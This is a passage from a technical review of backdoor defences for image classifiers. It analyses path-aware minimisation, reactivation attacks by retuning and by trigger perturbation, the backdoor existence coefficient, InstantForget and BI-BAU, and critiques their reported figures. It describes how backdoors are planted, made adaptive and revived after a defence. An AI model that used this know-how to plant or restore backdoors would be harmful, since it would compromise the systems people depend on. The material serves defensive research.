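Min and colleagues built a defence for this purpose, called path-aware minimisation (PAM). It starts with imitation triggered pictures made by BTI-DBF, gives them their correct labels, and adds clean pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data stops having much effect once the model labels the imitations correctly. PAM avoids this by computing each update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model:

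$$W' = W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the current weights and $\rho$ is the length of the step back. The model with weights $W'$ still tends to give the target label, so its errors show how to change the weights further. PAM applies that change to $W$, not to $W'$.

A longer step back (a larger $\rho$) made the backdoor harder to revive. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR after retuning was 33.3% with $\rho=0.1$, 10.1% with 0.3, 2.7% with 0.5 and 0.3% with 0.9. Clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over the same range. A defender can't measure the ASR, so Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ by keeping clean accuracy above a limit such as 92%.

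They also combined the same imitation pictures with FT-SAM's search for stable weights. That version's ASR returned to between 92% and 100% after retuning. Moving the weights away from the backdoored model specifically seems to matter, and making them stable isn't enough.

After retuning, a model purified with PAM has an ASR close to the clean model's, though it doesn't always match it. The table shows the ASR after retuning, averaged over the attacks tested on each dataset, with the backdoor planted by poisoning 5% of the training data.

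| Dataset | Clean model | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.4% | 7.5% |

The difference on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The difference on Tiny ImageNet is harder to dismiss as chance because it comes mainly from two attacks, BadNets and ISSBA, which have ASRs of 7.8% and 14.3%, compared with 0.8% and 2.7% for the clean model.

A good retuning score doesn't mean that PAM's models meet the definition either. If we apply PAM to the two-weight network with $\rho=0.5$, the detector's strength falls to about 1.5, from 1.73 after ordinary training, but its link to the output falls from 1 to about −0.5, so the patch now lowers the cat score. Retraining then needs five steps instead of two to raise the cat score above 1 again. Part of this extra resistance comes from overshooting, since the purified model gives a patched ship a cat score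 of about −0.7, while the clean model gives it 0.

PAM also depends on the imitation triggers. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues argue that PAM is weak against attacks whose backdoor task overlaps with the clean task, because BTI-DBF reconstructs their triggers poorly.

### Perturbing the trigger

Retuning requires access to the weights, which someone who uses a model through a website doesn't have. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Mingli Zhu and colleagues tested whether a slightly altered trigger could reactivate the backdoor without any change to the weights. They used 1,000 poisoned pictures to search for one small change that would work on triggered pictures in general. The change could alter each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

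The search can use the model's weights in the white-box version of the test, but in the black-box version it can only submit pictures and read the scores, up to 10,000 times per picture. Mingli Zhu and colleagues tried both versions on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks and six defences. The defended models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 17% with the original trigger, and the change found by the white-box search raised it to 94%.

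The same test gave an ASR of 85% on clean models, so most of that rise of 77 percentage points has nothing to do with any remaining backdoor. The table gives the clean-model comparison for all four combinations of network and dataset. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean | White-box, defended | Black-box, clean | Black-box, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
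| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

The defended models did worse than the clean ones in every comparison, so Mingli Zhu and colleagues have some reason to say that backdoors persist. The evidence is strong for Tiny ImageNet, where the gap is 31 percentage points in the white-box test, but weak for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the gaps are 9 and 3 points.

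Even those small gaps are partly due to defences that hadn't worked. The defence NC left the ASR unchanged for four of the seven attacks, and another, NAD, left it at 48% or more for three. The backdoors in those models were still active, so there was no suppressed backdoor to find. Without these two defences, the CIFAR-10 gaps shrink to 7 points in the white-box test and 1.5 in the black-box test.

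Averages over attacks hide some clearer cases. In the white-box test, I-BAU's average ASR was 84.8%, almost the same as the clean model's. But its ASR was between 89% and 100% for six of the seven attacks, and the seventh, at 22%, lowered the average. Comparing each result with the clean model's ASR for the same attack would show which ones indicate that part of the backdoor remains.

The size of the allowed change also matters. With larger changes, the white-box ASR approached 100% for every defence, so the test couldn't distinguish a good defence from a bad one. A clean model would probably reach a similar figure. A useful test should limit the change to a size at which the attack mostly fails on clean models, just as a retuning test should use only a few triggered pictures.

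Defences that train on perturbed pictures, such as SAU, have the opposite problem. SAU's ASR in the black-box test was 43%, well below the clean model's 57%. This could mean that SAU removed the backdoor, or only that it made the model harder to fool with small changes of any kind. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference, because Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues found that retuning usually revived backdoors in models purified with SAU.

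The ASR also doesn't measure other errors that a perturbation causes. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compares SAU with FT-SAM and a new pruning defence, IMS, on GTSRB. SAU's model gave the target label least often on images with perturbed triggers. But the models from all three defences classified about the same share of these images correctly, so SAU's model was often giving another wrong label.

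### Turning retuning into a perturbation

Min and colleagues designed a perturbation test that tries to separate leftover backdoors from ordinary errors. They first retune a copy of the purified model so that its backdoor returns. Then they train a small network to alter each picture so that the unchanged purified model gives the altered picture the same scores as the retuned copy gives the original picture. The network can change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255. They call this the query-based reactivation attack.

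Their first version had the same weakness as the test by Mingli Zhu and colleagues, because it also made clean models give wrong answers. They therefore added a term that penalises any alteration that makes an exactly purified model give a wrong answer. They used the purified model in place of a clean model, because one may not be available.

The revised version raised the attack success rate (ASR) of purified models by 66 percentage points on average, while the ASR of clean models stayed low. The same alterations rarely produced the target label on pictures without the trigger. An ordinary adversarial change would usually work with or without the trigger, so this result suggests that something in the purified models still responds to the trigger.

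The low ASR on clean models is less independent evidence, because the added term selects alterations that don't fool an exactly purified model, and such a model behaves much like a clean one. Still, if the purified models had kept nothing of the backdoor, it would be hard to explain why it is easy to find alterations that fool them so often and work only together with the trigger.

The test's name can also mislead, because using the finished alterations requires only queries, but building them requires a retuned copy and therefore the purified model's weights. The attacker Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues consider doesn't have those weights. He could purify a backdoored model himself, build the alterations on it, and hope they also work on the defender's version. When Min and colleagues tried alterations built for one defence on models purified by the others, the average ASR was 32%, which is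 a better guide to his chances.

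## Can the remains of a backdoor be measured inside the network?

Researchers can measure how closely a purified model's internal activations still resemble the backdoored model's. This often reveals similarities that the attack success rate (ASR) misses. But similar activations don't show that the backdoor still works, and a low similarity score doesn't prove that it is gone.

An activation is the number that a neuron outputs for a given picture. In the two-weight network, the patch detector's activation on a patched ship is 2 in the backdoored model, 1.73 in the purified model and 0.1 in the clean model. The purified and clean models therefore have different activations even though they give the same answers. On a scale where the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, the purified model scores (1.73 − 0.1)/(2 − 0.1), or 0.86.

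Mingli Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to real networks, where nobody knows in advance which neurons detect the trigger. They call their score the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC).

### From activations to a score

The calculation starts by finding the neurons that respond to the trigger. Mingli Zhu and colleagues use trigger-activated change (TAC), a measure from earlier work by Runkai Zheng and others. For each neuron $j$ in the backdoored model, it averages how much the activation $a_j$ changes when a picture $x_i$ receives the trigger:

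$$\text{TAC}_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_j(g(x_i))-a_j(x_i)\rVert$$

In an image network, each "neuron" here is a channel that outputs a small grid of numbers, and the double bars measure the change over the whole grid. In each layer, the neurons with large changes count as backdoor-related. The researcher then runs triggered pictures through the models and records the activations of those neurons and of the neurons with the same position numbers in the purified and clean models.

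Next, she compares the models two at a time with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a general measure of how similarly two networks represent the same pictures. Put one model's activations in a table $A$ and the other's in a table $B$, with a row for each picture and a column for each activation, and subtract each column's average. The simplest version of CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert A^{\top}B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F}$$

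where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. With a single neuron in each model, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation. If one neuron's activations on three triggered pictures are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are 2, 4 and 6, CKA is 1. If the other's are 1, 3 and 2, CKA is 0.25.

Two networks trained on the same kind of pictures will resemble each other to some extent anyway, so the last step subtracts the similarity that a clean model would have. Write $S_{ub}$ for the CKA between the purified and backdoored models in one layer, and $S_{cb}$ for the CKA between the clean and backdoored models. Averaged over $N$ layers,

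$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{layers}}\frac{S_{ub}-S_{cb}}{1-S_{cb}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is the backdoored model's similarity to itself. Suppose that in one layer $S_{cb}$ is 0.30 and $S_{ub}$ is 0.80. The layer's score is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, so the purified model has kept most of the extra similarity. A second layer with the same $S_{cb}$ but an $S_{ub}$ of 0.44 scores 0.20, and the BEC over both layers is 0.46.

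### High scores at a low ASR

Mingli Zhu and colleagues computed the BEC for models that had been backdoored by one of seven attacks and then purified by one of six defences. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, IAD, ISSBA, an attack with a smooth low-frequency trigger, and one whose trigger strongly excites chosen neurons. The BEC stayed high in models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero.

The comparison between FST and SAU is the most informative. The table shows each defence's average ASR on CIFAR-10 over the seven attacks, with the original trigger and with the perturbed triggers from the reactivation tests. It also includes the researchers' description of each defence's BEC.

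| Defence | ASR, original trigger | BEC | ASR, white-box perturbation | ASR, black-box perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 2.4% | Notably high | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2.1% | Relatively low | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | Relatively low | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | Relatively low | 84.8% | 60.3% |

FST and SAU look equally good on the ordinary ASR test. Mingli Zhu and colleagues suggest that their BECs differ because SAU's training resembles adversarial training, while FST mainly resets the final layer. This explanation fits FST's poor results in the retuning test. Pictures of the last four convolutional layers also fit this explanation, since the defended model shown still has strong activations in the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor.

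Mingli Zhu and colleagues also propose the BEC as an indicator of how secure a model is. For most attacks, they found a strong correlation between the defended models' BECs and their ASRs under white-box perturbation.

This support is weaker than it sounds because there are only six defences, so each correlation rests on at most six models. NC probably barely changed the four models in which it failed outright, so it is no surprise that they had a BEC near 1 and an ASR near 100%. The ASRs can also differ very little. For Blended, all six were between 98.4% and 99.9%, so even a perfect correlation would concern differences of no practical importance. FT-SAM, despite its relatively low BEC, did about as badly as FST in the white-box test and much worse in the black-box one.

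### The sigmoid and the clean model's score

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues use the BEC to check whether purification has changed more than a model's answers. They altered the metric in two ways, so their scores aren't comparable with the 2024 scores.

The first deals with negative scores. Mingli Zhu and colleagues give the BEC's range as 0 to 1, but nothing in the formula keeps it there. If $S_{cb}$ is 0.30 and $S_{ub}$ is 0.23, the layer scores −0.10, because the purified model resembles the backdoored model less than the clean one does. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues therefore pass the average through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a steepness of 4 and a centre of 0.5, it is

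$$\sigma(\text{BEC})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(\text{BEC}-0.5)}}$$

| Model | Raw BEC | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 1 | 0.881 |
| Halfway between the two reference scores | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Clean model | 0 | 0.119 |
| Less like the backdoored model than the clean one is | −0.5 | 0.018 |

The clean model scores $1/(1+e^2)$, about 0.119, so a purified model's score should be close to that value. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues instead interpret values closer to zero as a sign of effective removal. A score below 0.119, such as 0.018, means only that the purified model's activations are less like the backdoored model's than a clean model's are, and general damage to the network could also lower the score. Some of the purified models in the 2026 tests score below 0.119.

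The second alteration is to average over only the last ten of ResNet-18's 20 convolutional layers. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues argue that early layers capture general features and are more sensitive to noise. Another reason is that early layers tend to be similar in any two image networks, which makes the formula's denominator small. If $S_{cb}$ is 0.95 and $S_{ub}$ is 0.90, the layer scores −1, enough to cancel a later layer in which the backdoor is fully intact. Dropping the early layers avoids much of this noise, but it also ignores any part of the backdoor located there, and an early layer could pick up a local pattern such as a small patch.

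### What the BEC can miss

The BEC compares both the purified model and the clean model with the backdoored model, but not with each other. The two can be equally similar to the backdoored model without being similar to each other. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues nevertheless take their low scores to mean that their purified models are closer to the clean model than other defences' models are. To support this, they would need the CKA between the purified and clean models, which takes no extra data to compute.

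The choice of neurons causes a subtler problem. A purified model inherits the backdoored model's weights, so neuron 17 usually has a similar function in both, but it may have a quite different one in a clean model trained separately. CKA ignores the order of neurons within a selected group, but it is applied after the selection, so the group taken from the clean model is more or less arbitrary. This probably lowers $S_{cb}$ and raises the BEC of every model derived from the backdoored one, however well purified.

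An exactly purified model would show how large this effect is, because it also descends from the backdoored model. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues trained such models for their reactivation tests but left them out of the BEC comparison.

The comparison also depends on how many neurons the researcher selects. If she selects only the few with the largest TAC, she can miss a backdoor spread over many neurons with smaller TAC, but if she selects many, ordinary features will dominate the comparison. In attacks such as Refool and Narcissus, the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task, so no cut-off cleanly separates the two.

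CKA also doesn't measure how strongly the neurons respond. Suppose a detector's activations on three triggered pictures fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 0, 1 and 2 during purification. CKA is still 1, because the differences between the pictures are the same. Subtracting the averages removes any effect the trigger has equally on all triggered pictures, and for a fixed patch that could be most of its effect. In the two-weight network, where every patched ship produces the same activation, nothing would be left to compare and CKA would be undefined. The score of 0.86 came from comparing activation strengths, which the BEC doesn't do.

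So BEC can be high even when the detector has become too weak to change any answer. A low BEC also doesn't guarantee that the backdoor won't return, since it came back after retuning with some of the 2026 defences that had low scores.

Like the definition, the BEC is a tool for researchers, because computing it takes the real trigger and a clean model. Mingli Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can't train directly for a low BEC. (This has one advantage, since a score that defences can't train for is harder to game.)

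### Cutting out the trigger's direction

A researcher can test whether particular activations cause the attacker's answer by removing them and checking whether the answer changes. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) did this under conditions that no real defender would have. It tested 12 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, three for each of the BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG attacks.

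For each model, Yu took 5,000 training pictures with and without the trigger and recorded their features, the 512 numbers that enter the final layer. Subtracting one set from the other gives the shift that the trigger causes in each picture. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions that account for most of the shift. Projection removes those directions from the features of every picture and leaves the weights alone:

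$$h' = (I-\alpha\,UU^{\top})\,h$$

Here $h$ is the list of features, the columns of $U$ are the chosen directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of them to remove. Yu tried nine values for the number of directions, from 1 to 256, and six values of $\alpha$, then kept the combination with the lowest sum of ASR and the drop in clean accuracy. For all four attacks, the best choice was to remove the single strongest direction completely.

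| Attack | ASR after removal | Clean accuracy lost | Cosine with the target label's weights | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.9% | 1.9 points | 0.96 | −0.67 |
| WaNet | 68.3% | 2.3 points | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| Blended | 88.8% | 2.0 points | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| SIG | 94.1% | 0.8 points | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Only the BadNets backdoor came close to failing, even though Yu had the true trigger in every case.

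In all four models, the trigger pushes the features almost straight towards the target label. The fourth column shows this, since a cosine of 1 would mean that the direction runs exactly parallel to the final-layer weights for that label, and all four values are close to 1. This rules out the explanation that the method found the wrong direction for the other three models.

Other geometric measures did no better at explaining the failures. The trigger's effect in the early layers covers a small area for BadNets and the whole picture for the other attacks. This sets BadNets apart but can't explain why WaNet was easier to remove than SIG. Yu also measured how far the shift spreads beyond a few main directions. In one training run per attack, this correlated at 0.98 with the failure of projection, but the correlation fell to 0.28 over all 12 models, which shows the risk of drawing conclusions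 from one run.

### The score gap

Yu's preferred explanation uses the final scores. Let $m$ be the target label's lead over the next-highest score on a triggered picture. Let $\delta_t$ be how far projection lowers the target score, and $\delta_o$ how far it raises the highest of the other scores. The answer changes if

$$m-(\delta_t+\delta_o)<0$$

The backdoored model gave the triggered ship from the earlier table scores of 6 for cat, 1 for ship and 0 for plane, so cat, the target label, led ship by 5. If projection lowers cat by 3 and raises ship by 1, the gap is 5 − 4 = 1, and the prediction is still "cat". If it lowers cat by 3 and raises ship by 3, the gap is 5 − 6 = −1, and the prediction becomes "ship".

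Across the 12 models, the average gap had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of triggered pictures whose answer changed. Yu presents the gap as a reliable predictor, and it tracks the outcome better than the geometric measures do. But the gap is the target label's lead over the right label after projection, and by definition the answer changes when that lead becomes negative. In the example, the scores end up at 3 and 2 in the first case and at 3 and 4 in the second, which gives leads of 1 and −1. The high correlation is therefore close to a restatement of the result. Researchers can still use the gap to see how far a projection falls short, and whether the target score fell too little or the right one failed to recover.

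Yu's negative finding is more informative. Even if we know the trigger and completely remove a direction that points almost straight towards the target label, the backdoor can still work.

### Erasing the trace without the backdoor

Yu also tried LEACE, a published method for erasing a concept from a network's features. It makes the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from telling two groups apart, in this case triggered and ordinary pictures. The average ASR afterwards was 99.2%, so the trigger worked almost every time even though a researcher searching those features for a linear trace of it would have found almost nothing.

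Another of Yu's experiments suggests a reason. When Yu replaced the features of suspicious-looking pictures with zeros, the ASR was 99.8%. When Yu used the average features of ordinary pictures instead, it was still 83.1%. These networks seem to default to the target label when the features contain little information about any class, perhaps because 10% poisoning roughly doubles the number of training pictures with that label. If so, changing the answer requires both removing the trigger's influence and restoring strong evidence for the true class.

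Yu's proposed defence, InstantForget, flags pictures whose features lie unusually far from the ordinary average and replaces those features with the average for ordinary pictures outside the target class. This lowered the average ASR to 7.1%, though WaNet's remained at 27.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. Every flagged picture gets the same features and therefore the same label, so the method can't restore the true labels that complete unlearning requires. It also doesn't try to remove the backdoor from the network. The convolutional layers don't change, so the network's BEC would still be exactly 1.

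## Has any defence met the definition?

No published defence appears to meet the definition. BI-BAU, which Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues based on it, does well on triggered pictures, because the backdoor usually doesn't return after retuning. But BI-BAU loses too much accuracy on ordinary pictures to match a clean model, and Zhu and colleagues don't report the drift that their definition requires to be zero.

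### The missing measurement

Zhu and colleagues report clean accuracy, the attack success rate (ASR) before and after two reactivation tests, and the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). None of these compares the purified model's scores with the clean model's. Computing the BEC already requires a clean model, so they could easily have made the comparison by running both models on the same pictures and subtracting the scores.

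They also don't report how many triggered pictures get their correct label back, so the looser reading of the definition, which compares labels instead of scores, is untested on triggered pictures too.

On ordinary pictures, the difference in accuracy between a clean model and a purified one gives the minimum share of pictures on which they disagree. If the clean model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly and the purified model 86, they must give different answers on at least four. So a large loss of accuracy is enough to show that a purified model fails the definition, but a model with a small loss may fail too.

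### Ordinary pictures

BI-BAU has one version for a known target label and one for an unknown label. The figures below are for the unknown-label version unless stated otherwise. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it lowered clean accuracy by an average of 4.31 percentage points over eight attacks. In the reactivation tests, which covered ten attacks, clean accuracy fell by an average of 6.14 points, from 90.32% to 84.18%. Exact purification lowered it by 2.97 points in the same tests, even though it had the real trigger.

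Zhu and colleagues measure these losses from the backdoored model, while the definition compares the purified model with a clean one. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) gave each backdoored model a clean twin, trained with the same recipe and random seed but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant the backdoor. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, the twins were 2.06 points more accurate than the backdoored models before any defence. Fine-tuning then lowered the backdoored models' accuracy by another 2.10 points, leaving them about 4.2 points below their twins. A benchmark would normally report only the loss from fine-tuning, about half of that gap. If the models in the BI-BAU tests had a similar gap before the defence, BI-BAU's purified models are further from clean ones than its reported losses suggest.

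The starting accuracy can also make a defence seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. Zhu and colleagues purified two models with the WaNet backdoor, one for each set of tests. The purified models had almost the same accuracy, but the reported loss of accuracy was five times as large for one as for the other.

| WaNet model | Accuracy before BI-BAU | Accuracy after | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
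| Eight-attack comparison | 87.28% | 86.63% | 0.65 points |
| Reactivation tests | 89.54% | 86.05% | 3.49 points |

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in BackdoorBench. Fine-tuning tends to bring models to a similar accuracy regardless of where they start, so a model that starts with low accuracy seems to lose little or even to improve.

Zhu and colleagues attribute BI-BAU's loss of accuracy to the overlap between the backdoor and the ordinary task, but that is probably only part of the cause. Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on the clean twins, and two that, like BI-BAU, rely on adversarial examples, SAU and I-BAU, lowered the twins' accuracy more than that of the backdoored models. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.70 points, although they had no backdoor to remove. Xu and colleagues didn't test BI-BAU, but its ablation test, which switches parts of the method on and off,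 is consistent with this result. The table gives averages over BadNets, Refool, IAD and ISSBA.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | Not tested |
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 65.7% |
| Plus the terms that protect the clean task | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Plus the terms that target the backdoor | 80.8% | 6.8% |
| Plus both (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 5.5% |

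Plain adversarial training loses 5.2 points of accuracy, compared with 6.2 for BI-BAU. Adding the terms that target the backdoor lowers accuracy by another 4.3 points, and the protective terms recover most of that. So aligning the training with the backdoor does harm the ordinary task, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but BI-BAU would lose accuracy even without this alignment. The terms that target the backdoor also keep it from returning, which is good evidence for the idea behind Proposition 1, whatever the problems with its proof.

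Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide a large loss in one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) makes this criticism of defence studies in general and cites evidence that unlearning can harm the target class most. Zhu and colleagues don't give accuracy by class, so the overall loss of 4.31 points on CIFAR-10 could in principle be a loss of 43 points in one of its ten equal-sized classes.

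BI-BAU lost the most clean accuracy to attacks that its developers designed against it. They modified Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch so that, during poisoning, the network learns to give triggered pictures almost the same internal features as ordinary pictures of the target class. After retuning, BI-BAU still kept the ASR down to 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, from 92.4% to 74.8%. An attacker who knows about BI-BAU may therefore be unable to keep his backdoor, but he can cause its removal to greatly reduce clean accuracy. Any clean model as accurate as those backdoored models would disagree with the purified ones on at least 17 ordinary pictures in 100.

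### Triggered pictures after retuning

BI-BAU's best results come from the retuning test. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after retuning with one to five triggered images, depending on the attack.

| Attack | Exact purification | BI-BAU | PAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 3.6% | 58.1% | 96.9% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 4.3% | 20.0% | 45.2% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 12.8% | 19.4% | 96.1% |
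| Refool | 70.8% | 11.6% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| IAD | 0.8% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 68.5% |
| ISSBA | 26.1% | 7.0% | 1.9% | 73.5% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 33.8% | 69.6% | 88.1% |
| Narcissus | 2.6% | 20.9% | 72.7% | 93.8% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.0% | 4.9% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.0% | 19.0% | 45.6% | 53.9% |
| Average | 10.04% | 12.48% | 45.18% | 77.73% |

BI-BAU did far better than PAM and SAU. The other three defences tested, ANP, RNP and BTI-DBF, averaged between 51% and 68%. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that BI-BAU's average is close to that of exact purification, and conclude that it removes backdoors almost thoroughly.

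That conclusion depends heavily on two attacks, Refool and ISSBA, on which exact purification did badly. Without them its average is 0.4%, against 13.3% for BI-BAU. The difference is clearest on SIG, where retuning with two triggered pictures brought the ASR to 33.8% after BI-BAU but left it at zero after exact purification. BI-BAU therefore probably left part of the SIG backdoor in place.

The Refool result is a problem for exact purification as an ideal. Perhaps two pictures are enough to teach this trigger to any model, including a clean one. BI-BAU's 11.6% is evidence against this, though its adversarial training may slow the learning of a new trigger as well as remove the old one. Alternatively, this run of exact purification may have changed the model too little, since it lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points, while the runs for the other nine attacks lowered it by between about 2 and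 5. On Tiny ImageNet, after exact purification and retuning, Refool stayed at 0.1% but Blended returned to 42.3%, so the weakness doesn't seem limited to one trigger. Zhu and colleagues give a single figure for each case, with no measure of how much results vary between runs.

Results for a clean model would help to settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues don't include any. They write that clean models strongly resist retuning under the same settings, without giving figures. Min and colleagues reported low figures for clean models, but only for some of these attacks, and their settings may have been different. Zhu and colleagues report adding clean pictures equal to 0.02% of the training data, which would be ten pictures for CIFAR-10, while Min and colleagues retuned on about 1,000. The 0.02% may be a misprint for 2%.

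The query-based test, which alters triggered pictures but not the model's weights, is closer to the query-only attacker that Zhu and colleagues consider. In this test, the average attack success rate was 5.75% for BI-BAU and 1.47% for exact purification, compared with 30.72% for PAM and 45.74% for SAU.

### Other datasets and networks

BI-BAU's results are less consistent outside CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy and the ASR after retuning, each averaged over nine attacks for GTSRB and ten for the others. VGG19 is an older image network, and the vision transformer is a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of small squares.

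| Dataset and network | Accuracy lost, label unknown | Accuracy lost, label known | ASR, label unknown | ASR, label known | ASR, exact purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.1 points | 6.8 points | 12.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 4.6 points | 4.5 points | 4.7% | 11.3% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 11.5 points | 14.1 points | 31.9% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 8.1 points | 5.7 points | 19.3% | 18.5% | Not tested |

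Tiny ImageNet is the weakest case. The backdoored models classify only 48% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the known-label version loses more than a quarter of those correct answers. After retuning, the unknown-label version had an ASR of 96.7% on SIG and 66.7% on Narcissus, while exact purification stayed at zero on both. Knowing the target label helped a lot on this dataset, perhaps because with 200 classes, a search for any wrong answer may find the attacker's label less often.

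On the vision transformer, the BadNets patch, the simplest trigger, returned to 55.0% with the unknown-label version but only 0.8% with the known-label version. IAD showed the reverse pattern, returning to 10.4% with the unknown-label version and 47.7% with the known-label version, so a defender would have trouble knowing which version to trust. Accuracy losses also varied widely across attacks, and reached around 20 points for SIG with either version. Zhu and colleagues ran no other defence and no exact purification on this network, so these figures have no baseline.

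Zhu and colleagues also tested BI-BAU on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They planted two backdoors, BadNets and BadCLIP, the second of which was designed to survive fine-tuning. CleanCLIP, a defence made for this kind of model, left BadCLIP with an ASR of 92.1%. It weakened BadNets, but retuning raised that backdoor's ASR to 42.7%. They report that BI-BAU kept the ASR low for both attacks, before and after retuning, with a small loss of accuracy. This result is encouraging for larger models, but the test covered only two attacks and one rival defence.

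All of these averages come from BI-BAU settings that Zhu and colleagues chose by type of attack, which a real defender wouldn't know. The trade-off that $k$ sets between accuracy and the ASR was sharpest for attacks such as Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend, so a defender who used their usual value of 0.8 for everything would probably remove less of those backdoors. Using the more aggressive settings every time would presumably lower accuracy on backdoors that don't need them. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for one fixed choice of settings across all ten attacks, which a defender would want most.

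### Low BEC scores and fast relapses

Zhu and colleagues present BI-BAU's low BEC as separate evidence that it removes backdoors from inside the network. But SAU scores equally low, and backdoors came back after its use. The table compares the two defences on the seven attacks for which Zhu and colleagues report the BEC. On their scale, a clean model scores about 0.119 and the backdoored model 0.881.

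| Attack | BEC, SAU | BEC, BI-BAU | ASR after retuning, SAU | ASR after retuning, BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1730 | 0.1501 | 96.9% | 3.6% |
| Blended | 0.1150 | 0.1164 | 45.2% | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 0.1765 | 0.1764 | 96.1% | 12.8% |
| Refool | 0.1018 | 0.0853 | 88.5% | 11.6% |
| IAD | 0.1074 | 0.0141 | 68.5% | 7.0% |
| ISSBA | 0.0365 | 0.1855 | 73.5% | 7.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.0976 | 0.0287 | 93.8% | 20.9% |
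| Average | 0.115 | 0.108 | 80.4% | 9.6% |

On WaNet, the two defences have practically identical BEC scores, but their ASRs after retuning differ by 83 points. On ISSBA, SAU has a much lower BEC and a much higher ASR. Both defences' average BEC is slightly below a clean model's, so by this measure neither left any trace of the backdoor.

The BEC can also overstate how much of a backdoor survives. ANP scored 0.617 on BadNets and 0.585 on WaNet, which suggests that much of each backdoor remained, but the ASR after retuning was only 3.6% and 6.9%. Pruning can leave most of a network's activations largely unchanged while removing something the backdoor depends on.

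Some of the mismatch could be because Zhu and colleagues purified some models twice and don't say which ones they used for the BEC. But for SAU on Refool, accuracy and ASR are the same in both sets of tests, so both probably used the same model. That model has a lower BEC than a clean model would, and its backdoor returned with an ASR of 88.5%.

Retuning deserves more weight where the two measures disagree. An ASR of 96.9% on BadNets after retuning with five pictures means the backdoor is working again, and Min and colleagues' clean models stayed near zero in a similar test. SAU may have left the trigger detector in the earlier layers, which this version of the BEC does not cover, or left it too weak for the BEC to detect but easy to strengthen. The case for BI-BAU therefore rests on the reactivation tests, and the BEC scores add little to it.

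### Inconsistent figures and outside checks

Several figures in the BI-BAU paper look like copying errors:

- For the known-label version on CIFAR-10, SIG and Narcissus have identical accuracy (77.22%) and identical ASR (1.60%) before retuning, though their figures after retuning differ.
- BTI-DBF has a BEC of 0.1639 for both BadNets and Blended.
- On GTSRB, all four of RNP's figures for BadNets are the same as its figures for Adaptive-Patch.
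- BTI-DBF has an ASR of 5.6% on Blended in one set of CIFAR-10 tests and 82.6% in the other.
- The text gives BTI-DBF an ASR of 80.88% on Narcissus, but in the table that figure belongs to NC, and BTI-DBF has 1.44%.
- In the test of adapted attacks, the average for the undefended models is printed as 94.16% accuracy and 98.30% ASR. The printed figures for the two attacks actually average 92.36% and 86.80%.

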